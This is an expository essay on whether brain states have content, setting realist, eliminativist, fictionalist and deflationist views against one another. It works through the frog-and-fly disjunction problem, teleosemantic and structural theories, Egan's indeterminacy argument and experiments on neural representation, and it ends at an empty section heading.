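# Do brain states really have content? Realism, anti-realism and deflationism in cognitive science

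## What it means to say that a brain state has content

Cognitive scientists explain capacities such as seeing and reaching by supposing that the brain contains representations, which are internal states that stand for something else, often something outside the body. For example, a neuroscientist might say "These cells represent edges" about neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Some V1 cells fire fastest when a line or boundary at a particular angle crosses a particular part of the visual field. *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (Drayson, 2025) holds that appealing to representations is what separates cognitive science from behaviourism, the earlier school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without inner states.

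Philosophers disagree over whether sentences that attribute content to brain states are literally true. Realists think they are. Eliminativists and fictionalists think they are not, but differ over whether scientists should keep using them. Deflationists, above all the Rutgers philosopher Frances Egan, accept the brain states and the computations but regard talk of what the states are about as an informal aid that the theorist supplies. To follow the dispute, one needs to see how much a scientist asserts by saying that a brain state represents an edge.

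### Five claims in one sentence

Philosophers use the word "vehicle" for the physical state that does the representing, which here is a pattern of firing. It can be uncertain which physical thing is the vehicle. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, lists single neurons, the activity of whole populations and synchronised activity among the proposed candidates. But nobody in the debate denies that cells in V1 fire, or that their firing has causes and effects.

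The scientist usually also has a theory on which the vehicle takes part in a computation. In David Marr's 1982 theory of early vision, a filter takes the light intensity at each point of the retinal image and outputs a measure of how the intensity changes across the image. It computes ∇²(G ∗ I), where I is the image, G is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) blur that removes noise, and ∇² adds up the second derivatives. Where the output changes sign, the intensity changes sharply, which often marks the edge of an object. Someone can accept that the cells exist but doubt that they carry out this computation. Some researchers prefer to describe cognition with differential equations that track how the whole system changes over time, without any operations on symbols.

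The further claim that the state is about edges is not part of the mathematics. Egan (2013) points out in *How to think about mental content* that the same filter would compute the same function in the auditory system. The linguist Noam Chomsky accepts the structures and processes in Marr's theory but denies that they are about anything. Egan reports that, on Chomsky's view, "representing an edge" is loose talk, at best a convenient way of sorting structures by their role in processing.

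Martínez distinguishes two things that someone who thinks the firing of V1 cells is about edges has to explain. The first is why the firing counts as a representation at all, when the colour of the cells does not. The second is why it represents edges and not something else. A similar question arises for place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a certain spot. Most researchers think these cells represent places and not days of the week, and a theory of content should give a principled reason for this.

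Realists also claim that what a brain state is about does not depend on us. A forester can learn a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree uses them, so if they represent anything, they represent it only to the forester. A scientist with an electrode in V1 can likewise use the firing as a sign of edges. Realists hold that the firing represents edges for the animal, and would have done so even if no scientist had ever recorded it.

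Finally, the scientist implies that being about edges helps to explain what the animal does. This does not follow from the other claims. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, defends realism but grants that vehicles typically act on one another through properties other than their meaning. One could therefore give a complete causal account of how a stimulus leads to movement without mentioning content. Shea thinks content adds an account of how the system's inner workings connect with the surroundings in which it has a task to perform. Egan thinks that plain facts about causes and the normal environment already supply this.

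### Vehicle, content and error

A street map illustrates the terms "vehicle", "content" and "accuracy condition". The map's vehicle is the sheet of paper with ink on it. Its content is what it represents, for instance that the station lies north of the river. Its accuracy condition is the circumstance in which it is right, in this case that the station does lie north of the river. (Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* uses the broader term "satisfaction condition".) If the city moves the station to the south bank, the map becomes wrong, even though its vehicle and content have not changed.

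Vehicle and content also differ in their causal roles. When a reader follows a written instruction to turn left, the ink contributes to the turn by reflecting light into the reader's eye, and the content has no separate effect. Egan observes that a representation in the brain likewise has whatever effects it has through its vehicle. Researchers can therefore trace a vehicle's causes and effects while leaving open what it represents, or whether it represents anything.

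A map of a town represents the town, but not vice versa, even though the two resemble each other equally. Representation must therefore involve more than resemblance, even if, as Shea says, the match between distances on paper and distances on the ground seems crucial to how maps work.

The comparison also has a weak point, because the people who make and read maps know the conventions, while V1 has no such readers. Sprevak and Fallon note in *Intro to the Symposium* that our grasp of representation comes from external and conventional cases like maps, diagrams and written language, and that many difficulties arise when theorists carry assumptions from these cases over to the brain.

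A map misrepresents when its accuracy condition fails, and so does a person who believes that a white wall is red. A motor command to move the arm is neither true nor false, but it can still be a bad command, one that should not be carried out. Many philosophers regard the capacity to get things wrong as essential to representing. Egan illustrates the contrast with smoke and tree rings, which have what the philosopher Paul Grice called natural meaning. Smoke means fire in the sense that it comes from fire. If an observer sees a grey cloud over a hill and takes it for smoke when it is dust, the mistake is the observer's, because there was no smoke to misrepresent anything.

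To represent the world as being a certain way is to rule out its being otherwise, and a state that is correct whatever happens rules nothing out. A theory of content therefore has to allow for error. Martínez illustrates this with a toy theory, which he rejects, that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose that state R is caused by a red wall in normal light and also by a white wall lit by a hidden red bulb. On the toy theory, R means "a red wall, or a white wall in red light", and it is correct on both occasions. Every apparent mistake becomes one more thing that R means, so R can never be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) makes the same point about belief: a state is a belief that today is sunny only if it is true on sunny days and false on the others.

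A scientist who says that a V1 cell fired mistakenly at a shadow must assign the cell a content narrower than "whatever makes this cell fire". Egan concludes more generally that a theory cannot determine when a state is in error unless it can assign the state a definite content.

### The naturalistic constraint

A theory of content has to explain what could make the firing of some cells be about edges. Most theorists of content accept the naturalistic constraint, which says that it must be possible to state whatever fixes content without using the notions of meaning, reference or intention. In the usual version, a theory has to give at least a sufficient condition for a state to have a particular content, without using these notions. The constraint rules out the answer that the firing is about edges because scientists interpret it that way, which would make the content depend on the scientists.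 It also rules out the answer that the brain takes the firing to mean an edge, because "takes to mean" is what the theory has to explain.

Egan traces the motive to Hartry Field (1975) and Jerry Fodor (1987). Field denied that there are any ultimately semantic facts. On his view, there are no facts about meaning beyond the facts of physics, chemistry, biology and neurophysiology, and whatever parts of psychology and the social sciences can be expressed without semantic concepts. Fodor argued that a realist about meaning has to be a reductionist to some extent. If meaning is a real property, it must either be identical with some non-semantic property or supervene on such properties, so that two things could not differ in meaning without differing in some other way. Both argued from the conviction that meaning is not a basic ingredient of nature.

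Computational theories also seemed to promise a fully mechanical account of the mind. But Egan points out that if such a theory had to take the meanings of its internal states as given, it would explain our cognitive capacities without explaining meaning itself.

Shea reads the constraint less strictly. He asks for illuminating connections between content and non-semantic properties, and for content to be at least compatible with supervenience on the physical, but he does not insist on a reduction. Many special sciences, after all, deal in properties that nobody can reduce to physics. Tyler Burge rejects the demand to naturalise content. As *Content Pragmatism Defended* (Coelho Mollo, 2017) describes his view, the role of content in a successful science justifies accepting it, and content needs no more naturalising than the fundamental entities of physics do. This position, known as primitivism,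 is a form of realism about content that does not promise to say what content consists in.

Accepting the constraint has the awkward consequence that a theorist may not settle what a state represents by asking which answer gives the better explanation, since what counts as better depends on what somebody wants explained.

### Ramsey's five conditions

Fixing content is only part of the task. A theory should also make clear why it is worth calling something in the brain a representation. William Ramsey took up this question in the book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), and Egan extracts from it five conditions on a theory of mental representation. In plain words:

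1. A mental representation should do a job reasonably like that of the familiar cases, such as sentences and maps.
2. What the state represents should make a difference to the part it plays in cognition.
3. The theory should not turn too many things into representations. If it covers plainly non-representational objects, something has gone wrong.
4. The theory should not help itself to understanding. An inner map is no use as an explanation if it needs an inner reader who already knows what maps mean.
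5. Nor should the theory explain representation away, leaving only states that pass a signal from one place to the next.

The ban on positing an inner reader who interprets brain states is in some tension with the ban on explaining representation away, because the more completely a theorist replaces understanding with mechanism, the more the result will look like a chain of causes that represents nothing.

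Ramsey's own argument relies mainly on the demand that content make a difference. Sprevak (2011), in *Review of Representation Reconsidered*, recounts the example of a gun's firing pin. The pin reliably transmits the pull of the trigger, and its maker put it there to do so, but nobody would say that it represents the trigger. Ramsey thinks that neuroscientists who speak of edge detectors in V1 have likewise shown only that the cells respond reliably to edges and that the rest of the system uses the response. Sprevak replies that an edge detector, unlike the pin, is part of a wider model of the surroundings, and that treating its activity as standing for edges helps explain why the animal succeeds.

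Philosophers also disagree about the conditions themselves. Egan rejects the requirement that content be causally relevant because she thinks it gets the order backwards. Theorists choose contents that bring out a state's causal role, she argues, so naturally the contents look relevant to it.

### Four answers

The main positions differ in which of the scientist's claims they accept. The table uses the sentence about edges as its example. It concerns cognitive content, which is content about the things a capacity deals with.

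| | Content realism | Eliminativism | Fictionalism | Deflationism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a physical state that does the causal work? | Yes | Yes, but it carries no content | Yes, but it carries no content | Yes |
| Does it take part in a computation? | Usually yes | Eliminativists differ | Fictionalists can say either | Yes |
| Is it about edges? | Yes | No | Not literally | Only relative to a theorist's gloss |
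| Is that so whatever anyone's interests? | Yes | The question does not arise | No | No |
| Does its content explain behaviour? | Yes, in part | No | No, though talk of content is useful | Strictly speaking, no |
| Should scientists keep talking of representation? | Yes, and mean it literally | No, or not in a finished science | Yes, as a useful fiction | Yes, as an informal gloss |

Fictionalism is easily confused with deflationism. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, classes fictionalism as a form of eliminativism and compares it to describing subatomic particles as tiny planets, a picture physicists find useful but do not believe. Egan denies that deflationism is a kind of fictionalism. Unlike fictional objects, the vehicles in a computational theory are as real as genes and cause things.

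Deflationists do not attribute independent content to brain states. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan holds that mental states, including neural states, have meaning and accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, an informal characterization that the theorist gives for some purpose. Egan also speaks of mathematical content, a complication that the table leaves out. Mathematical content consists of the numbers or other values that a system's inputs and outputs stand for when a theorist describes the system as computing a function. In Marr's filter, these are light intensities and their rates of change, treated as the arguments and values of the function.

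### Neural content and beliefs

The word "eliminativism" can mislead because it also names an older doctrine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* (2003) defines that doctrine as the claim that common sense is deeply wrong about the mind and that some or all of the mental states it posits do not exist. In the early 1980s Paul Churchland and Stephen Stich made arguments of this kind about beliefs and desires.

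In the pattern of argument that Sprevak describes, one first says what description a thing would have to satisfy to be a belief, such as the one from everyday psychology. One then argues that nothing satisfies it and concludes that there are no beliefs. Ramsey argues in the same way against much talk of neural representation, starting from a description that a representation would have to satisfy. But the two conclusions concern different things. Beliefs and desires belong to whole persons, while the states that scientists find in V1 are subpersonal, meaning that they belong to parts of a person, who need not know that they exist. Coelho Mollo reserves separate terms for the two, "intentional content" for beliefs and "representational content" for the states of subpersonal systems.

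A philosopher can hold either doubt without the other. One might expect a mature science to drop beliefs but keep neural representations. Another might deny that any neural state has content but still accept that people have beliefs, provided that having a belief does not require a sentence or a map in the head. Orlandi reads Egan as holding that common-sense psychology leaves open how the brain realises beliefs, which allows for this second position.

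The grounds for believing in the two kinds of state differ as well. Drayson notes that Descartes, Locke and Hume identified "ideas" by their content and ascribed them through introspection. The representations of cognitive science are physical vehicles that scientists can identify by their form, function or physical properties, and the case for them depends on how successful the theories that posit them are. People can tell by reflection that they are thinking about an edge, but they learn nothing about V1 that way.

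## What could fix the content of a brain state

A realist who accepts the naturalistic constraint has to find a relation between a brain state and the world that determines what the state represents, whether or not anybody is studying the animal. The main proposals appeal to what causes the state, to the function it acquired through evolution or learning, and to a match between the structure of the brain and that of its surroundings. Philosophers have tested most of them on the example of a frog catching flies.

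### The frog and the fly

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its view. In the frog's usual surroundings, such things are often flies, which are food. But the frog will also snap at a BB, a small metal air-gun pellet. Some inner state, often labelled R in the literature, links the seeing to the snapping.

 

Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described the relevant cells in the frog's eye in 1959. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, points out that later research found that the processing is more complicated and also involves several midbrain structures. Philosophical discussions of the frog therefore simplify this processing.

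R could mean that a fly is present, that frog food is present, or only that a small dark moving thing is present. These contents agree about ordinary flies but not about odder cases:

| What is there when R occurs | If R means "fly" | If R means "frog food" | If R means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passing fly | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| A moving BB | Error | Error | Accurate |
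| A small, dark, edible beetle flying past | Error | Accurate | Accurate |
| A motionless fly, with R firing because of nerve damage | Accurate | Accurate | Error |

The choice decides whether a frog that swallows a BB has misperceived it, or has perceived it correctly and had bad luck.

### Causes and information

The idea that a state represents whatever it varies with comes naturally from how scientists work, but it makes content too broad. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, asks how researchers decide that a structure in a frog's visual system is a motion detector. Roughly, they notice that it fires when something moves in front of the frog. If varying with motion were all there is to representing motion, we would have the same problem as with the toy theory about red walls. BBs set off R too, so R would mean "fly or BB or anything else that sets it off". Philosophers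 call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list of alternatives joined by "or".

Fred Dretske made the idea more precise in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R indicates a condition C, in his sense, if the probability of C given R is 1 under the local background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door wherever only people ring doorbells. If squirrels started pressing doorbells there, the ringing would no longer indicate that someone is at the door.

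Indication leaves no room for error, since R cannot indicate C when C is absent. Dretske therefore proposed that a state means "cat" if only cats set it off while the animal was learning, and that anything else that sets it off later counts as a mistake. This hardly helps with the frog, whose response is presumably innate. Even if a frog had trained only on flies, they would all have been food and all been small, dark and moving, so its training would not show which of these R means.

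Jerry Fodor proposed in 1990 that the content of a state is fixed by how its causal links depend on one another. Suppose that cats set off a state, and that large rats also do so on dark nights. On Fodor's view, the state means "cat" if the link with rats would not exist without the link with cats, but the link with cats would still exist without the link with rats. This one-way relation is known as asymmetric dependence.

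Applied to the frog, the test compares two cases. If frogs lost their response to small dark moving things, they would also miss flies. If flies turned white, frogs would miss them but still snap at other small dark moving things. The response to flies therefore depends on the response to small dark moving things, and not vice versa, which suggests that R means "small dark moving thing". But the same reasoning might also imply that R means a pattern on the retina, because frogs respond to small dark moving things only through the retinal patterns they produce.

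Choosing between near and distant causes is a general difficulty for informational theories. Egan observes that everything on the causal chain from a cat to the inner state, including the catlike pattern on the retina, seems to qualify as what the state represents. Yet perception is normally about things at a distance. People who see a chair across the room try to walk over and sit on it, which they would not do if they represented only a pattern on their retinas.

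### What the state is for

Teleological theories, also called teleosemantics, allow for error by appealing to biological function. On the usual account, a part's function is whatever past parts of its type did that helps explain why the type survived. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but only the pumping explains why animals still have hearts. A diseased heart has the function of pumping even if it cannot pump. Similarly, if a brain state has the function of occurring when there is food, it can still occur when there is none, and it is then in error.

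Dretske adopted this idea in 1986 and saw a difficulty in it. Some ocean bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free sediment. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. The bacteria have then misrepresented where the sediment is if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have made no mistake if the function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Both descriptions of the function fit the bacteria's evolutionary history, since the magnets helped them find sediment by responding to the field.

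Dretske's solution was to reserve determinate content for creatures that can keep learning new ways of detecting the same thing. The state then has no fixed list of nearby signs, and only the distant thing stays constant. But Barry Loewer replied that learning ends at death, so every creature's list is finite. The requirement also seems to exclude innate senses, and Dretske later dropped it as a condition for having content.

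Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, sets out a basic teleological theory with two conditions. R has the content p if:

- R's evolutionary history sets a standard on which R should occur only if p; and
- the same standard pairs each other state in R's family with a different condition.

The second condition excludes background circumstances such as oxygen in the air, which every state in the family needs equally. In the frog, different members of the family correspond to different locations, so a fuller statement of R's content would be "there is a fly at location x".

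This theory excludes BBs, because snapping at BBs never helped the frog's ancestors, but it does not determine which of the other candidates is the content. The ancestors got food by catching flies, and they caught flies by responding to small dark moving things, so all three help explain how they survived. Bergman reports Martínez's observation that R is more likely to be true when it occurs if it means "small dark moving thing", but a true R is worth more to the frog if it means "frog food".

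Ruth Millikan looks at the systems that use the state, which she calls its consumers. The tongue and the systems behind it can do their job only if there is something nourishing to catch, so on her account R represents food. She likewise holds that a bee's dance can mean "flowers over there" even if there are often no flowers, because the occasions when other bees did find flowers explain why bees still dance.

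The difficulty is deciding which of the conditions for success belong in the content. Karen Neander raised it with male hoverflies, which chase females. Chasing a female helped the line survive only if she was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. Millikan's theory therefore seems to imply that a male misrepresents if he chases a female that a bat is about to eat. David Papineau tries to limit the conditions by asking what the consumer does on its own, without help from other systems. In the frog's case, it catches flying insects. Bergman asks why the answer is not "non-poisonous flying insects", given that the frog has no other system for avoiding poison.

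On Neander's own theory, content depends instead on what the system that produces the state has the function of responding to. The best evidence comes from toads. Cells called T5-2 in the toad's optic tectum, part of the midbrain, fire rapidly when an elongated object of roughly the right size moves lengthwise. They respond this way to a worm, a cricket or a strip of cardboard, but not to a worm that an experimenter has stunned, hung up and moved sideways. Neander concludes that the cells represent something worm-like in its shape and motion, and that frogs likewise represent something small, dark and moving. When a frog snaps at a BB, its visual system has not malfunctioned, so Neander sees no reason to say that it has made an error.

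Here the content may shift toward nearer causes instead, because the cells also respond to patterns of light on the retina, which set them off more directly. Neander added a principle to exclude such near causes, but Bergman cites several critics who think it fails.

### Shared structure

Robert Cummins, William Ramsey and Oron Shagrir have each proposed that some brain states represent things the way maps do, by sharing a structure with what they represent. An exact match in structure is called an "isomorphism". It pairs the elements of two systems one-to-one, so that elements in one system stand in a relation exactly when their partners stand in the corresponding relation in the other.

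Place cells are the standard example. Cells that stand for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and a rat may use this pattern to plan a route. Shea (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Author's Reply*, counts this as structural representation only if a relation between vehicles (being active together) itself stands for a relation between the things represented (being close together). It is not enough for a cell's activity to increase with some quantity in the world.

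Since resemblance alone is not enough for representation, these theories also need to say which structure the animal uses. Another problem is that isomorphisms are easy to find, as Egan (2018) points out in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*. Suppose we pair each of ten place cells with a different object, chosen arbitrarily, and call two objects "linked" if their cells tend to be active together. The links between the objects then have the same structure as the pattern of joint activity among the cells. A realist must therefore restrict the relations that count, for instance to ones that matter to the animal's behaviour.

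In the frog, structure could help to explain how R represents a location. If neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, the layout of the cells matches the layout of the space in front of the frog. But the match is the same whether the things at those locations count as flies, food or small dark objects, so structure does not help to explain which of these R represents.

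### Shea's combined account

Shea, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, combines these ideas. On this account, called varitel semantics, content depends on correlations or structural correspondences that help to explain how a system performs its tasks. A task function, in the sense that matters for animals, is an outcome that meets two conditions:

- The system produces it robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
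- Something has stabilised it. Either it helped the system's ancestors to survive and reproduce, or the animal learned to produce it through feedback, or it helps the animal itself to stay alive.

The system must also perform the task by running an algorithm over internal states that correlate with, or correspond to, relevant features of the surroundings. A state usually correlates with many things, so Shea selects the correlation that plays an "unmediated" role in explaining how the system performs its task, meaning that its role doesn't depend on a further correlation.

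Suppose a rat sets off from location L and finds food, and the success reinforces its choice of route. One of its place cells was firing when it set off. The firing correlates with being at L, but also with being near a black dot on the floor. Setting off in that direction led to food because the rat was at L. The dot helps explain this only if we add that being near it makes it likely that the rat is at L. The cell therefore represents L.

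By the same reasoning, the frog's behaviour became established because there was a fly where the tongue struck. The fly's blackness provided no nourishment and is relevant only because most small black things in the frog's surroundings are flies. So R does not mean "small dark moving thing", and a frog that snaps at a BB is in error. On this account, R also represents the distant cause (the fly) rather than the near one (the pattern on the frog's retina), because frogs survive by eating flies.

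Shea qualifies the verdict that R means something like "fly" in two ways. It may be unclear whether the relevant cause is the biological category "fly" or the ecological category "flying nutritious object", and to that extent the content is indeterminate. The verdict also holds for the simplified frog, whereas real animals usually use such an early signal for several purposes, which would favour a content like "little black thing".

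The account relies on a distinction between success and failure, but Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science: Content without Function*, doubts that cognitive science is about success. Psychologists explain why people who have glimpsed "stamp" become more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture, and why one patient has delusions of grandeur while another believes that they are dead. These explanations mention representations throughout, but it is hard to say what would count as success in such cases. Shea replies that cognitive science explains a wider range of behaviour than the outcomes that fix content. Misrepresentation also explains failure, as when delusions damage a patient's life, though this reply suits delusions better than the furniture list.

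### The indeterminacy argument

Egan takes the disagreement over the frog as evidence for a pragmatic account of content. The argument has the following steps:

1. If R has content, there is one definite condition under which R is accurate.
2. The natural relations between R and the world fit several such conditions and do not choose between them.
3. When theorists nevertheless settle on one condition, their explanatory aims do the choosing.
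4. So nature alone does not fix the content of R.

An eliminativist could stop after the second step and conclude that R has no content. Egan's third step is that "explanatory focus resolves indeterminacy", meaning that the definite contents scientists ascribe depend on what they want to explain. Egan suggests that someone who wants to explain the frog's place in its environment will probably choose "fly", while someone who wants to explain how its visual system works may prefer "small dark moving thing".

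Egan adds more abstract rivals from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The linguist could translate the word as "rabbit", but also as "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage" (a brief slice of a rabbit's life). Nothing the speakers do would decide between these translations. Similarly, a detector of fly stages would feed the frog just as well as a detector of flies. Egan thinks theorists write "fly" because the public language they use divides the world into lasting objects.

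These rivals are a less serious problem than the others. There is a fly in front of the frog exactly when there is a fly stage in front of it, so R would be accurate on the same occasions under either description, and an R caused by a BB would be an error under both. If content is just the condition under which a state is accurate, it is not obvious that there are two contents here. The difference matters only on a finer-grained view, on which two contents can differ even if no possible situation would make one accurate and the other inaccurate. The choice between "fly" and "small dark moving thing" is more serious because it affects which of the frog's responses are mistakes.

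### Whether content must be determinate

Orlandi and Ramsey both deny that indeterminacy rules out independent content. Orlandi argues that even if nobody can specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent, it does not follow that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends entirely on our interests. Some ascriptions are plainly wrong because of how the mechanism works and where the animal lives.

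This reply could mean that R has a definite content which nobody has managed to state, in which case the realist still has to say what fixes it. Or it could mean that R's content is itself somewhat indefinite. Bergman defends the second view by comparing R to a vague word. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man stops being bald, yet "bald" has a meaning, and it is wrong to apply it to a man with a full head of hair. R is indefinite within similar limits. It may mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing", but it does not mean "helicopter". Bergman imagines a talking frog that hears a sentence with exactly this range of meanings and can still use it to decide when to snap.

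Bergman also has a positive argument, which starts from the fact that philosophers who have studied the frog for decades disagree about both what R's content is and how to determine it. Bergman thinks the best explanation is that there is no single right answer, and that R has several contents, each of which corresponds to a real standard set by the frog's evolutionary history. But if contents depended on explanatory purposes, as Egan believes, one would also expect philosophers with different purposes to disagree in this way.

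The tolerant view also has trouble with error. If R has all three contents, it is accurate in every respect when a fly goes by. When a BB goes by, it is accurate as a report of a small dark moving thing but inaccurate as a report of food, so there is no answer to whether the frog has simply made a mistake. Inedible dark specks are the most likely source of error in the wild, so the view is least definite in the cases for which philosophers wanted a theory of error. Bergman can accept this and say that the different contents serve different explanations. But Egan can accept the same evolutionary facts, and the two would then disagree about whether each of these standards of accuracy should be called "content".

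### Whether the natural facts leave rivals standing

Neander and Shea both argue that the facts narrow the choice of content much further than Egan allows. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) replies to Shea that flies, small dark moving things and nutritious flying objects all cause R to fire, and that these facts are equally objective. She argues that the explanation mentioning nutritious objects seems more direct only because Shea has already described the frog's task as getting nutrients. In her view, Shea is relying on a preference for simple and transparent explanations, which the naturalistic constraint forbids.

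Shea answers that "unmediated" applies to the explanation of how the behaviour became established, not to how R comes to fire. Whether something caused a frog to survive does not depend on who is asking, just as a box tips the scales because of its mass, even though its volume may go along with its mass. The choice of content also makes the explanation more transparent, but this is a by-product and does not determine what the content is.

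This answers the charge that Shea simply prefers tidy explanations. But it is less clear that the causal facts exclude darkness. If the fly had been white, the frog would not have snapped and would have gone hungry, so in one ordinary sense the fly's darkness did help the frog survive. To exclude darkness, Shea needs to ask the narrower question of which property of the object made the snap benefit the frog, given that the frog had snapped. That question has an objective answer, but it remains open why that answer should fix content, rather than the answer to the question of what made the frog snap.

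Neander gives the other question priority. Scientists explain how a toad recognises its prey by tracing how its brain extracts visible features from the light on its retina. Neander thinks only a content that mentions those features fits this explanation. So two realists who appeal to natural facts reach opposite verdicts on the BB. Each theory narrows the choice of content considerably once one accepts its assumption about which facts matter.

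The failure of past theories does not show that no theory could settle the matter. Neander calls that inference an "argument from despair", and realists can fairly say that scientists in every field compare rival theories by their explanatory merits without making the subject matter depend on anyone's interests. Egan also worries that a theory might pick out a single content only by adding many conditions. If the relation it describes between brain and world becomes too elaborate, it will be unclear why that relation, rather than some other, should make a state mean something.

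### Whether the theorist's aim does the choosing

Egan's example of the two theorists works only if each needs to ascribe a content to the frog, which Neander denies. An ecologist needs the concept of prey to describe what toads prey on, but the toad doesn't need that concept. A biologist can explain how toads stay fed by saying that they recognise a certain visible pattern, that edible creatures often display it, and that recognising it sets off the hunt. This explanation does not require the toad to represent food as food. Only someone explaining the toad's cognitive capacities needs to get its contents right, so Neander gives precedence to explaining those capacities.

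Theorists interested in different cognitive capacities do not end up with rival contents either. The toad's T5-2 cells help it recognise a target, locate it roughly and turn towards it. A full account of their content might be "worm-like motion at such a place; turn towards it". The toad could be right about what the target is and wrong about where it is. A theorist who mentions only one part of this complex content is being selective, but is not inventing anything.

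Differences of method are harder to resolve. Some philosophers want contents that make sense of an animal's behaviour as beliefs and desires do, which favours the content "food". Followers of the psychologist James Gibson hold that perception begins with the opportunities things offer, such as being edible. Researchers who study information processing expect the visual system to represent visible features before any invisible ones. Neander finds the last approach the most illuminating but does not try to show that it is the only good one.

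Neander thinks realism would survive even if two of these methods turned out to be equally good in the long run. On her view, R would really have the content "food" relative to one method and "small dark moving thing" relative to the other, and something in the frog would have to make each ascription right for its method. Egan agrees that the facts impose limits. For instance, nobody could justify reading a brain state as a stock-market index unless the state was causally connected to the market.

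Neander's reply shows that content can be relative to a method without being unreal. But it gives up something realists usually want, a single answer to what R represents for the frog. A realist who accepts the reply has to explain why an animal that uses none of these methods should have a content relative to each of them.

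## Whether neuroscience has shown that representations exist

Neuroscientists explain how animals see, remember and find their way by saying that the animals' brains represent things, and many of these explanations seem to work. The success of these explanations might give us reason to believe that brains contain representations, even while philosophers disagree about what fixes the content of a representation such as the frog's R.

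### The argument from success

In *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, Richmond summarises the usual explanation of navigation. Cognitive scientists had long suspected that animals find their way with a map in the brain, and the discovery of place cells in the 1970s seemed to reveal part of it. Place cells are in the hippocampus and work with cells that respond to the direction of the animal's head and the distance it has travelled. The brain seems to track the animal's position by adding up its movements, a process called path integration. This would explain how an animal can take an efficient route home from a place it has never visited.

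The realist argues as follows:

1. The best-supported theory of how rats navigate posits representations of places.
2. We have reason to believe in the things that our best-supported theories posit.
3. So we have reason to believe that rats' brains contain representations of places.

The second step is a standard form of scientific realism. According to Drayson, both sides in the dispute over representation usually accept it and disagree about the first step. Opponents of representation think the best theories of intelligent behaviour will describe oscillating neurons or dynamical systems rather than representations. Fictionalists resist the argument by denying that a useful theory must be literally true.

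The argument also leaves unclear which of a theory's claims its success supports. A theory of navigation posits cells that tend to fire in certain places, connections between them and a way of combining their signals. If the theory predicts well, that is evidence for all of these, but it is evidence that the firing also has an accuracy condition only if that claim contributed to the theory's success.

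### The claim that neuroscientists have observed representations

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, make the stronger claim that neuroscientists now routinely observe and manipulate representations, though they grant that representations began as theoretical posits in the nineteenth century. They compare representations to neurons. Scientists once disputed whether nerve fibres form one continuous network or consist of separate cells, and better stains and the electron microscope eventually settled the question.

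Their definition of a sensory representation is a version of teleosemantics. A state represents that P if the system that produces it has the function of producing states that carry the information that P and can guide behaviour with respect to P. Here a state carries the information that P if it raises the probability of P, which is a weaker demand than Dretske's probability of 1. To observe such a representation, experimenters must establish three things:

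- The signal carries information about something outside the system.
- A range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar external states.
- The system uses the signals to guide behaviour.

The tests for motor representations are similar, except that the signals must correlate with future states of the body or surroundings and help bring them about.

One of their main examples is MT, an area of the monkey's visual cortex in which almost every neuron prefers movement in a particular direction. Activity in MT correlates strongly with how well monkeys judge the direction of a moving stimulus. When experimenters electrically stimulated a spot where the cells preferred one direction, monkeys tended to respond as if the stimulus were moving that way. When they inactivated MT with a chemical, the monkeys became much worse at judging motion but no worse at other visual tasks.

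Other experiments concern things that are no longer in view. A monkey stares at the centre of a screen while a spot flashes somewhere else. After a delay, usually 1 to 40 seconds, it earns a reward by moving its eyes to where the spot was. Most neurons in the prefrontal cortex keep firing during the delay, and which ones fire depends on where the spot was. This activity could be a memory of the spot or a plan for the eye movement. To tell these apart, experimenters trained monkeys to look in the opposite direction from the spot on some trials. Activity depended on the spot's location in 59% of the neurons and on the direction of the eye movement in 25%.

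Thomson and Piccinini add a general argument that something in the animal must carry information through the delay. Let X be the position of the spot, Y the state of the brain during the delay, and Z the eye movement. If X affects Z only through Y, then

I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z),

where I measures how much information one variable carries about another. This result is the data processing inequality. If the eye movement reveals where the spot was, the brain must have held at least as much information about the spot in the meantime. But the inequality applies to any chain of causes, including Ramsey's firing pin. If a gunshot tells us that somebody pulled the trigger, the movement of the pin must carry at least as much information about the trigger. So the inequality shows that something carries the information, but not that it represents anything.

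Their example closest to place cells is a "false memory" experiment. Researchers genetically tagged the cells that were active while an animal was in one chamber. They later used light to reactivate those cells while shocking the animal's foot. When the animal returned to the original chamber, it froze, although it had never been shocked there.

Thomson and Piccinini do not discuss the representation of space, but place cells seem to pass their tests. When a place cell fires, the rat is more likely to be in a certain spot, different cells correspond to different spots, and the rat seems to use this activity to choose its route.

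However, the frog's R would pass the tests under each of its rival descriptions, because it raises the probability of each thing it might represent and guides the frog's behaviour towards all of them. The definition also requires a function, but none of the tests measures function separately from use. The experiments are strong evidence that certain neural states carry information and that animals use it, but they do not establish which of the things a state carries information about is its content.

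### Looking for maps in the brain

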